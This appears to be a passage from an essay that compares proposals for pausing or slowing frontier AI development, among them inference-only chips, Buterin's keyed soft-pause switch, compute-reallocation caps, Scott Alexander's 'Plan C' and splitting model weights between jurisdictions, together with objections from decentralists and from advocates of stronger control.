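In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere made a proposal that doesn't use keys. They want factories to stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models efficiently but are impractical for training new ones. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, one of them, the philosopher Wesley Holliday, suggests a pause of perhaps ten years.

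| Design | If nobody acts | Can it single out one owner? | Who has power over a finished chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft pause | All covered chips stop | No | Three bodies |
| Offline licences | Each chip stops when its licence runs out | Yes | Whoever issues licences |
| Flexible guarantees | The current rules stay in force | If the rules allow it | Whoever must sign new rules |
| Inference-only chips | Existing models keep running | No | Nobody |

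Inference-only chips look most attractive to a decentralist because they have no switch that someone could take control of. But Holliday mentions that the chips could be set up to run only approved models, which would bring back a gatekeeper. The chips also do nothing about a model that turns out to be dangerous after release, whereas Buterin's scheme could at least slow it down.

None of these designs governs the world's chips yet. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes roughly the current state of the field, in which a small group of engineers is working on technology that could make a slowdown possible.

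### Objections from decentralists

Some decentralists object to any computer that needs permission to run, however many people give the permission. One precedent is the Clipper chip, which the American government proposed in 1993 for encrypting phone calls. Each chip had a secret key that would let the police listen in. Two government agencies would each hold part of the key, so that neither could use it alone. Critics pointed out that both agencies belonged to the same government. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use the chip's encryption while defeating the police access, and few people bought the chip.

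Buterin's scheme is less intrusive because the keys reveal nothing about what anyone computes. A more practical worry is that governments would later extend it to ordinary computers. Buterin thinks people would strongly resist this because having to go online once a week would be a nuisance. That seems optimistic, since phones and laptops are almost always online and much commercial software already checks its licence over the internet. A better protection is that consumer chips would lack the component, so extending the scheme would take years and a public fight.

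Supporters of faster progress reject the aim itself. Society Speaks' *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) presents a debate between Buterin and Guillaume Verdon, founder of the computing company Extropic, on whether anyone can or should steer AI progress. Buterin accepts part of the case for faster progress. He thinks that delaying technology does great harm and that whoever cheats most will get ahead in a world that tries to stand still, so he wants a pause of a year or two instead of a permanent limit.

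He is wary of other restrictions, especially those that discriminate between users. In October 2026 he supported the Chinese company Moonshot AI's decision to leave advanced hacking skills out of its model's training data. According to iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad*, he said that discriminating between uses is much less serious than discriminating between users. He feared identity checks everywhere and a society in which nationality and credentials decide who may use the best models. A pause that stops all industrial chips together is consistent with this view, since it restricts every user equally.

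### Objections from people who want more control

People who favour stronger control doubt that developers will restrain themselves long enough for such a scheme to work. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) argues that a company loses customers, investors and researchers with each week of delay, so no company wants to slow down first. OpenAI has said in its safety framework since 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Buterin's switch would remove this problem by stopping all the companies at once, but someone has to install it before the emergency.

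They can also argue that a soft pause is too blunt. The 80,000 Hours article points out that governments could stop companies from building more powerful models while people kept using the current ones. A soft pause would stop most development and most use, including the use of AI to defend computer networks, and keyholders who knew this might hesitate until it was too late.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a gentler method. AI companies would disclose how they use their compute, an independent auditor would check the disclosures, and a cap would limit the share used to make models more capable. In the paper's example, a 15 percent cap would cut that share from 64 percent, a reduction by a factor of about four, and leave more compute for customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay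 an explosion of AI self-improvement by a year, which is about as long as the shortest pause Buterin has in mind. They think this delay would most likely be insufficient, so they would use the year to set up a more durable regime.

Others would trust a careful company with a large lead. The writer Scott Alexander has defended keeping this option open under the name "Plan C". As Buterin (2026) understands the plan in *Contra Scott on SURA*, companies that care about safety would race ahead, pause among themselves when AI was about to become dangerously superintelligent, work on making one system safe, and release it just before less careful rivals caught up.

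Buterin explained to 80,000 Hours why a lead matters. If every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if the growth rate itself rises, whoever is slightly ahead pulls further away. He nonetheless objects that Plan C works only if nobody else adopts it. In his essay of 28 November 2026, he judges plans by whether the world would be better if everyone acted on them, and if several companies each trusted only themselves to arrive first, they would be racing. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports a second objection, that the plan assumes a powerful system can be made safe and that the leader can keep control of it under pressure.

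A supporter of Plan C could reply that Buterin's rule is only useful if rivals follow it too. If a reckless company won't stop, a careful one that holds back may just lose its influence. This is probably the strongest argument for Plan C, and it also supports a switch that doesn't depend on the reckless company's consent.

It is less clear how much hope Buterin still has for a pause. Dobler (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin warnt*, reported on 3 November that Buterin considered it hopeless to try to slow AI and warned against safety for only a few. Six days later Francis (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*, reported that Buterin backed slowing the race to build AI data centres. He may think a slowdown would be good but is unlikely.

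EconoTimes also describes a newer suggestion of his, a "transparent sandbox" in which a model's weights would be physically split between jurisdictions. If three countries each held a third of a model, for example, every question would have to pass through all three, and any of them could stop that model without turning off anyone else's chips. The arrangement would need no new hardware. But the developer that trained the model would have had all the weights and could have kept a copy, unless the countries had split the training as well.
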